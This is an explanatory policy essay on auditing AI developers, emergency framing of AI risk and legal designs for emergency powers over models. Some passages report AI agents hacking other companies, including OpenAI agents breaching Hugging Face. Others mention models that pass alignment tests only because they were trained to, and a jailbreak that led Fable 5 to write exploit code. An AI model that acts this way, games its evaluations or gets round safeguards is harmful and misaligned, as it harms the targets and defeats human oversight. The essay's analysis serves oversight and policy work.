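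### What an AI auditor can measure

The auditors in Gujarat measured dust with standard equipment and compared it with a legal limit. If an engineer later measured five times as much, the auditor had probably lied or done the job badly. Some questions about an AI company can be checked in a similar way. Did it wait the 14 days it promised before using a new model in research? Does its monitoring cover every agent it runs? Could a model in a test reach the internet? Two competent auditors with full access should give the same answers, so the clearing house could send a second one to check the first.

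The most important question is whether a model might escape human control, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure this. Models may do well on alignment tests only because they were trained to do well on them. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify.

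Honest auditors could get different results even when they use an agreed test. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, and two auditors each run 500 tests. Each has a 39 per cent chance of seeing it, so there is a 48 per cent chance that only one will report it. A clearing house that punished auditors for disagreeing would be punishing them for differences due to chance. If it paid them for matching a second opinion, as Gujarat did, they might learn to guess what the other auditor would say.

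Differences in judgment add to the disagreement. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence about the July models but still differed over whether the models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's independence doesn't prove that its judgment was right.

Apollo and Cotra draw different conclusions from this. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that embedded evaluators can verify or disprove. Cotra thinks evaluators should first investigate the risks more openly, as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Publication would let other companies copy what works and help outside scientists tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. Apollo's approach suits promises that a company has already made precise, while Cotra's is better when nobody yet knows which precise questions to ask. The redactions in METR's November report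 are a more serious problem for Cotra's approach, because it depends on outsiders seeing the evidence.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of these evaluations and the independence of the evaluators. A clearing house could do much to make evaluators more independent and could pay for better science, but changing who pays for an unreliable test wouldn't make it reliable.

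Someone also has to act on honest reports. Gujarat's factories sent their audits to a board that could close a factory or cut off its electricity, which gave the dirtiest ones a reason to clean up. A regulator with similar powers over AI developers would need to read the clearing house's reports.

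## Whether calling it an emergency justifies acting fast

Congress could take years to create a regulator with such powers, and some politicians think that is too long. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. His speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare an emergency, as Gioino notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Sanders was using emergency framing, which means presenting a risk as so urgent that governments should shorten or set aside their ordinary procedures.

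### Four premises

The argument for speed has four premises:

1. The harm could be irreversible.
2. Little time is left to prevent it.
3. Ordinary procedure would take longer than that.
4. Fast measures would reduce the risk.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false even if the others are true. An asteroid due in 200 years could do irreversible harm, but governments could prepare for it at their usual speed. A fast ban on the wrong technology would not prevent the harm. Politicians often give evidence for the first premise and assume the rest follow.

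The third premise needs scrutiny because ordinary procedure isn't always slow. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue by ordinary votes within two weeks of the Treasury's request. AI bills have stalled largely because members of Congress disagree and President Trump objects. Calling the situation an emergency would help only if it changed some of their minds.

### Sanders's case for a ban

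In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

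Sanders relies on experts for the first premise. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them, along with Amodei, Musk and Meta's Alexandr Wang. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that some people think such warnings are hype for the industry. That might explain an executive's warnings, but it's a poor explanation for Hinton's and Bengio's, since they don't sell AI models.

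The evidence that time is short is weaker. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach in July, and that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted to AI systems hacking other companies. These incidents show that developers don't fully control their models now, but not how soon a model could do irreversible damage. Sanders also cited recent outages in banking and air travel, but the administration says these weren't major coordinated cyberattacks (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

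Sanders's office gives a better reason not to leave the matter to companies. Meta and OpenAI said last year that they would stop development if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises.

In the speech, Sanders compared AI to an unsafe toy and to a restaurant that makes its customers ill. In both cases, though, the authorities act against one product or business after someone has been hurt. If the harm could be irreversible, a closer comparison is a new medicine, which its maker can't sell until a regulator approves it.

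The fourth premise is the hardest for the bill to meet. The official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. That could include models already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If a court ruled that Astra met the definition, the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of a product that people already used. Part of a committee's job is to catch such problems, which takes time.

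The pause could also last a long time. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, mostly out of existing agencies, and the department still took about 18 months to begin full operations. An AI agency would have to hire scarce specialists and write rules before developers could resume work. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that China would not stop in the meantime, and that the ban would give up tangible benefits because of mostly speculative risks.

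### Amodei's case for faster law

Amodei wants Congress to move faster, but in his second pacing essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In June he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. He wrote that four years earlier AI models could hardly program, but that they now did most of the programming at the leading developers. Congress can take several years to pass a law. He feared that policymakers' first steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

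This supports the second and third premises better because it compares the speed of AI with the speed of legislation. But the comparison depends on Amodei's forecast that AI will match "a country of geniuses" if current trends continue for another year or two. A slower trend would give Congress more time.

The same essay explains why slow government is often good. Governments have grave powers, and regulators may know too little to use them well. Amodei thought that a detailed AI law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless requirements while missing the main dangers. Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy. He writes that the least important requirements on a fixed list can easily take up 95 per cent of the work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's policy.

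Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices, and asked for compulsory testing only once it thought the dangers were clear. Amodei says the most powerful models may eventually need controls like those on nuclear materials, but he doesn't want to impose them yet.

Anthropic published its own legislative proposal alongside the essay, so a Congress that wanted to act quickly would have a company's draft ready to use. Karpf argues that people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough" to stop giving him so much power. Amodei's interest in the outcome doesn't make his forecast wrong, but it is a reason for Congress not to rely on the same people for both the deadline and the draft legislation.

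### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI will transform society as fast as its developers expect. They agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit how fast society changes. AI might find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

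They also question how soon AI will be able to improve itself without people. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Amodei says AI is already speeding up the development of its successors. Both could be right, because a system that can't run a research project may still save researchers a lot of time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, and the result could soon change as models improve.

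Slow adoption protects against some dangers more than others. A bank that takes five years to adopt AI gives its staff five years to prepare, but a swarm of AI agents can attack the bank's computers even if the bank hasn't adopted AI.

Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience against such dangers and call it the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely on every developer building a safe one. A hospital with good backups could recover from an attack by any model, including one that a pause in the United States wouldn't have stopped.

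They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time. They also want serious reform of existing institutions, which they see as a source of stability. An emergency measure that bypassed these institutions would leave the institutions no better prepared for the next danger. But reform takes years, so if Amodei is right about how little time is left, most reforms would come too late.

### Fear and neglected probabilities

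The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Probability Neglect* (2002) why people may demand action without asking how much it would help. When an outcome is frightening enough, they think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Sunstein cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock or a $20 penalty.

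| Chance of the bad outcome | Typical payment to avoid the shock | Typical payment to avoid losing $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $7 | $1 |
| 99 per cent | $10 | $18 |

The risk in the second row is 99 times as high, but people would pay only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. They were much more sensitive to the odds when only money was at stake.

Human extinction is far more frightening than an electric shock, so voters may react to a 1 per cent chance of it much as they would to a 10 per cent chance. They may then support a law that barely reduces the risk as readily as one that nearly removes it. This is a reason to ask for separate evidence for the fourth premise.

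Sanders told the Senate, "I would rather be safe than sorry." In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that this principle can't guide policy, because every option carries risks. A pause might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cure or let a less careful country take the lead.

However, Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophic outcomes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thinks governments may then reasonably guard against the worst case, as long as the precautions don't cost too much or create equally serious risks. Experts do give probabilities for an AI catastrophe, but they disagree so widely that the exception may apply.

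### How emergency language changes a debate

In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how an ordinary political issue becomes a security issue, a process they call securitisation. Someone declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation, and demands measures outside normal politics. If the audience accepts this, the government can act in ways that people wouldn't otherwise tolerate, such as keeping decisions secret or skipping a vote. Anyone who asks whether the measures are worth it may seem not to care about survival.

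The three scholars generally regard securitisation as "a failure to deal with issues as normal politics", but they accept that it is sometimes unavoidable, for example when a country faces an implacable aggressor.

Sanders has taken only the first steps. The Senate didn't vote after the speech, and the bill has not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. Sanders also asked for an act of Congress, which members could debate and amend. The government came closer to the danger described in the theory in June, when it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models and the company had no set procedure for getting them back on the market.

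Securitisation theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, and it can't show whether they are right. If all four premises were true, having less debate could be justified.

The geographer Mike Hulme made a related criticism in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019). Calling something an emergency suggests that a short burst of exceptional action will end the danger, but societies will have to manage climate change for generations. Hulme also worries that governments will cut emissions at the expense of other goals, such as reducing poverty. Governments could make the same mistake with AI if preventing superintelligence left them no time to address fraud or job losses.

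Deadlines are a particular problem. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Hulme and colleagues, 2019) warns that when a deadline passes without an obvious disaster, some people may stop believing the warnings and others may decide it is too late to act. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends between March and September 2027. If nothing has happened by then, opponents will probably call his warning a false alarm, although he was describing what such a swarm could do if safeguards didn't improve.

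The comparison with climate change has limits. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide makes warming slightly worse, so there is no single date after which action is useless. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, action after that date would be useless, though nobody would know the date in advance.

### What the words do to readers

The critics and the campaigners both assume that emergency language strongly affects people. Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested this with climate news. Participants read tweets that appeared to come from the Associated Press and showed a headline, a picture and the start of a story. The tweets used either "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change", and the stories covered the effects of climate change, action against it, or both.

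The wording of climate news had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies, intended political action or the belief that people could solve the problem together, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). The word "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy. Feldman told Grist that the researchers were "pretty surprised" by how little the wording mattered. The subject of the story had more influence. Stories about the effects of climate change caused more fear and less hope than stories about action.

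In *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?* (2024), Bruine de Bruin and colleagues randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of several terms. People were more concerned about "climate change" than about a "climate emergency", according to USC Price School's *Just say “climate change”*. The researchers recommend familiar terms because people may respond less to unfamiliar ones.

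These results may not carry over to AI. Most participants already had opinions about climate change that one word was unlikely to shift, while opinions about AI may be less settled. The experiments also tested brief exposure, and a politician who repeats the word for years could have more effect, in either direction.

Another concern is that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from harms that AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, about present problems such as bias, or about its benefits.

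Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because members can worry about both but have limited time to work on them. When a committee spends an hour on superintelligence, it has less time for children's safety online.

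### Acting now or waiting a year

Even if the danger is uncertain, a government may do better to act before it knows more. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. If it is, and the government doesn't limit it, there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in the coming year and a 50 per cent chance of one later. A disaster would do society 1,000 units of harm. A limit would prevent it, but society would lose 5 units of benefit in the first year and 45 in total after that.

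The expected loss from a year without a limit is:

0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10

After the first year, the government has to decide whether to impose the limit. If it has learned whether the AI is dangerous, it needs the limit only if the answer is yes, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 45 = 9. If it has learned nothing, it should still impose the limit, because the limit costs 45 and the expected loss without it is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100.

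| Choice now | Expected loss if the year teaches nothing | Expected loss if the year settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit | 50 | 50 |
| One-year limit, then decide | 50 | 14 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 55 | 19 |

If the government can only choose between a permanent limit and waiting, waiting is better when there is more than about a 14 per cent chance that the year will settle the question.

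A one-year limit does better than waiting in both columns, because it causes a loss of 5 and prevents an expected loss of 10. But that assumes the government would lift the limit if the AI proved harmless. If there were more than a 14 per cent chance that an unnecessary limit would stay in force, waiting would be better, even if the year settled whether the AI was harmless.

The table also assumes that researchers learn as much in a year under the limit as in a year without it. If they learned nothing under the limit but would have settled the question without it, the one-year limit would lose 50, while waiting would lose only 19. Amodei made this kind of objection to a pause in 2023. If researchers can still learn much more from today's models, as he thinks, they would have plenty to study under a limit on building stronger ones.

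Whether the damage from a disaster can be reversed also matters. If society could repair most of it, so that the loss was 100 instead of 1,000, a year without a limit would bring an expected loss of 1. The limit would bring a loss of 5, so the government should wait.

The limit also has to remove enough of the risk to justify its cost. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected practical safeguards to remove roughly 40 per cent of the risk of catastrophe, or somewhat more. In the example, a limit that removed only 40 per cent of the risk would prevent an expected loss of 4 in the first year but would still cost 5.

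Finally, people disagree about how likely the danger is. Assuming the original cost of a disaster, a fully effective one-year limit is worth having only if the chance that the AI is dangerous is above 10 per cent. Sanders would probably put the chance higher than that, and ITIF lower.

### Measures worth taking under either view

In a statement quoted by Newsweek, Representative George Whitesides, a founder of the new House caucus on AI safety, called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, looked for measures in between. They wrote the list in August 2026 for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and it concerns the risk that AI will automate AI research. They aren't sure that slowing development would do more good than harm, so they wanted each measure to:

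- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

Fist and colleagues recommend giving the US testing centre at least $84 million a year, about eight times its present budget. That would cost each American adult about 32 cents a year, which few people would regret even if AI turned out to be safe. They also want the centre to place staff inside AI companies. Congress would protect whistleblowers and require developers to report safety incidents and publish the principles they train their models to follow. But Fist and colleagues oppose forcing companies to publish the science behind their models.

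Other recommendations would prepare the government to act later. The testing centre would draft guidelines that set thresholds for unacceptable risk. If automated research crossed one, the government would consider moving staff and computing power away from the riskiest work and towards safety or useful applications. The centre and the industry would also develop methods for rivals to check how each other's data centres are used. By some estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on such methods.

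In the act-or-wait example, measures like these would make a year of waiting more useful. If better testing raised the chance of settling the question within the year from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected loss from waiting would fall from about 51 to 37. Drafting the guidelines in advance would also save time, which would make the third premise less of a problem.

Some people would regret these measures more than others. One of the seven areas they cover is extending the American lead over China, which is meant to gain time and bargaining power. Sanders wants the two countries to work together on AI safety, and someone who thinks the race between them is the main danger could regret a policy that intensifies it.

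Preparation is also a poor substitute for restraint if the danger is close. More testers might detect a dangerous model within days, but the guidelines would only lead officials to consider a response, and someone would still need the legal power to stop the developer.

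## Emergency powers and how to limit them

The US government can already stop some AI products quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest models for customers worldwide. Congress hadn't voted and no judge had heard the case. The department used an export control, which doesn't require the president to declare an emergency.

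### What the president can already do

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency by signing a document. The declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has written into other laws. The Brennan Center for Justice counts more than 130 such powers.

The most used is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if the threat comes largely from abroad. It could stop a Chinese company from renting American computing power, but it is a poor fit for an American developer with American customers. It also exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

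The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders and collect information about an industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report their largest training runs, a requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Early in 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on terms the company had refused. Congress wrote the act to get companies to produce more, so it isn't well suited to halting a company's work.

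Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department normally sets controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. According to Just Security, this power covers activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and the department has used it fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letter to Anthropic as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

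### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and ruled out compulsory licences for new models. Hyperdimensional argues that Anthropic therefore had good reason to think it could release Fable 5 without explicit approval.

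The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

The concern came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls only after the company refused.

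Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced what attackers could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome of its own tests, but the government had also seen the Amazon report and could check the results.

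Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange for the US lifting restrictions on its advanced AI models, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that his department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

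In late June, before that dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions from the Commerce Department's testers. On 7 July a source said the administration had cleared a full release, which OpenAI scheduled for two days later.

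A White House official disputed this account, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That was formally correct, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Later in July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that developers who ignored the voluntary process now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global (2026)).

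### Quick, but on uncertain legal ground

The government stopped Fable 5 in an evening. Kessler said the letter hadn't needed review by other departments, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Officials can already stop a model, so Congress doesn't have to rush just to give them that power.

However, the control cut off all customers only because Anthropic couldn't verify their nationality. A developer that could do so could have kept serving Americans. The letter also let Anthropic's American staff keep using the models internally but barred foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem. A similar letter couldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. R Street, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints.

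The legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's essay casts doubt on this, because users see a model's answers but not its weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law went that far.

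A legal-technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, so the government gave up little of its claim to such power.

Other developers learned that the department could stop a model, but they didn't learn what would lead it to do so. The order came ten days after Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order, which made it look like a punishment. But the pressure on OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that officials were also worried about security.

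### What happened to earlier emergency measures

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act partly because four old emergencies, one dating from 1933, were still in force. An emergency now ends after a year unless the president renews it. By early 2026 presidents had declared roughly 90 under the act, and about half were still in force. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions. There can be good reasons to keep sanctions in place, but after 40 years they are no longer a response to a sudden event.

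Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones.

The expiry dates did little until 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the business-records section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The leak gave members of Congress a reason to object. The section was due to expire in June 2015, and Congress renewed it only after banning bulk collection. Both sections lapsed in March 2020.

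A hasty law can also turn out better than its critics expect. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that Congress had adopted ready-made ideas with little debate. Most existing research suggested that several of them wouldn't work. For example, the act restricted consulting by a company's auditors, although most studies had found no link between this consulting and worse audits.

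Romano was right that Congress had given little attention to costs. The Securities and Exchange Commission had estimated that complying with the section on internal financial controls would cost each company an average of about $91,000 a year. A 2005 survey of mostly large companies put the first-year cost at more than $4 million.

Later evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley was more favorable. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and found that costs had fallen and the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved. The review couldn't establish whether the benefits exceeded the costs, partly because the law had covered most listed companies at once, leaving few good comparisons. Regulators simplified the expensive audits in 2007, and Congress exempted small companies from them in 2010. Because of these corrections, the law's history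 supports revising hasty laws more than it supports never passing them.

### Triggers agreed beforehand

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House want governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically when specific conditions arise. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict an AI system and contact other governments. An automatic trigger makes it harder for officials to put off an unpopular decision, or to act against a company they dislike on a weak pretext.

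American bank regulators already have a trigger for emergency action. Since 1991 the law has generally required them to close or take over a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets. But the Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that such triggers hadn't prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund. The trigger came too late because a bank's capital often falls only after its loans have gone bad.

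Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, which could serve as a trigger for emergency powers over AI. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. If a government adopted the scale, the developers would have written the test for shutting down their own products.

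ARI would require each developer's safety framework to specify when the developer must stop. If the two sides disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, development or release would halt until they settled it. ARI also proposes a "residual" emergency power for dangers that the government's minimum standards don't cover, since no list of triggers is likely to be complete.

### Expiry dates

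Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the law authorizing such orders would expire after nine years. A short limit suits an order because it heavily burdens one company and the evidence for it can change within days. The law needs a longer limit because a regulator takes years to hire inspectors and learn how to use them.

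Shorter time limits on the law itself would be risky. The Great American AI Act, the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have ended its main duties on developers after three years, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. If Congress had an 80 per cent chance of renewing those duties each time, they would have had a 64 per cent chance of lasting nine years, which would have required two renewals. An unrelated budget fight could have caused them to lapse, even if the danger had grown.

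The opposite failure is that Congress renews the powers routinely, as it did with the Patriot Act. Congress would have more evidence for each vote if the law required the regulator to report, some months beforehand, how often it had used its powers and whether the danger had proved real.

### Prompt court review

Courts can rule quickly on the use of emergency powers, but they don't always. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills eight weeks after he ordered it. After President Trump began imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in February 2025, a year passed before the Court ruled that the act didn't allow them, and importers had to pay the tariffs in the meantime.

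Anthropic's other dispute with the government falls between these cases in importance but moved faster than either. On 26 March 2026, about three weeks after the Defense Department formally labeled it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic won a preliminary ruling against that decision, Faegre Drinker reports. At that speed, a court would have ruled on Fable 5 at about the time it came back anyway. A challenge over Fable 5 would also have been harder, because the export-control law exempts decisions made under it from the usual grounds for suing an agency.

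ARI would let named senior officials issue an order first and justify it afterwards. If the government went to court within 72 hours, the order would stay in force while a judge considered it, but would lapse if no ruling came by a fixed deadline. To keep it in force longer, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Anthropic's draft bill would instead make the Commerce Department go to court before blocking a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, Hashim reports. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

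The main weakness of court review is that judges aren't AI experts. They may accept whatever officials tell them about national security, or demand more proof of a new danger than anyone can provide. A court-appointed technical adviser could help with both problems, if the court could find one with no ties to the developer.

### A duty to publish reasons

The public could read the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it four days later. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it restricted all foreigners. It also didn't specify what military use the models allowed.

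If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have checked whether it was treating similar models alike, and other developers could have learned what to fix. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied to everyone.

Publishing all the evidence could be dangerous, because attackers could learn how to use a jailbreak from a detailed account of it. Officials could instead publish a summary and give the technical evidence to the court, the developer and a few members of Congress. They might still use a vague summary to hide a weak case, so the judge would need the power to order them to release more.

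### Making Congress vote

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in both chambers, without the president's signature. Since the Supreme Court struck down that kind of procedure in 1983, Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto to end an emergency. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared over the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress couldn't override him.

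Members of both parties have proposed ending emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approves them. A president would then need a majority in each chamber to continue an emergency, instead of just over a third of one chamber to block a veto override.

Requiring Congress to approve an emergency order within a month would be a strong check on abuse, but a deadlocked Congress could let a necessary order lapse. The Senate's 60-vote requirement could block approval, so the law would have to guarantee a vote by simple majority. Even then, members would have only a month to judge a technical dispute. It would make more sense for courts to review orders against single companies and for Congress to vote on restrictions that cover the whole industry.

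### Three designs compared

| | ARI | Anthropic's draft | Chatham House |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allows the government to act | Severe harm that is present or imminent | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, as the bill defines it | Conditions that each government sets in advance |
| First step | Senior officials issue an order | The Commerce Department petitions a court | The powers start automatically |
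| Court's role | Extends or ends the order | Decides whether to block the model | Limits the powers, by a procedure left to each government |
| Greatest risk | Officials misuse the first 72 hours | A block comes too late | The danger isn't on the list |

Anthropic's draft would also bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc, and would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set its own standard for a safe model, so only Congress could correct a threshold that proved too strict. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Since June, Anthropic has had good reason to fear arbitrary orders, which may explain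 why its draft makes blocking a model so hard.

### A threshold that officials can meet in time

A strict threshold for using emergency powers prevents abuse by requiring strong evidence, but the strongest evidence that a model is dangerous is the damage it has already done. The harm from a lower threshold depends on how long a mistaken order lasts.

Suppose officials receive 25 warnings, each about a different model, and five of the models are dangerous. With a low threshold, officials would stop all 25 models, while with a high threshold they would stop two of the dangerous models and one harmless one. Each dangerous model left running does 100 units of harm, and stopping a harmless model does 1 unit of harm per day.

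| Total loss | Mistaken stops last 19 days | Mistaken stops last 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 380 | 60 |
| Strict threshold | 319 | 303 |

The strict threshold is slightly better if mistaken orders last as long as the one against Fable 5, but the low threshold is far better if they last three days. A law could therefore allow a three-day order on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence to extend it. ARI's design partly follows this approach. A government could abuse it by issuing one short order after another, so the law would need to forbid a second order based on the same evidence.

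The example assumes that three days is enough to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one, but Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence about Fable 5 and improving its safeguards. Without more testers on call, a judge would have to extend many orders only because nobody knew yet whether the model was dangerous.

Some harm also can't be undone, even within three days. An open-weight model can't be recalled once it is released, so officials would have to act on tests done beforehand. Officials also can't stop an incident they don't know about, and OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. ARI would apply its rules to models in internal use and make developers report safety incidents promptly, but this wouldn't cover incidents that developers fail to notice.
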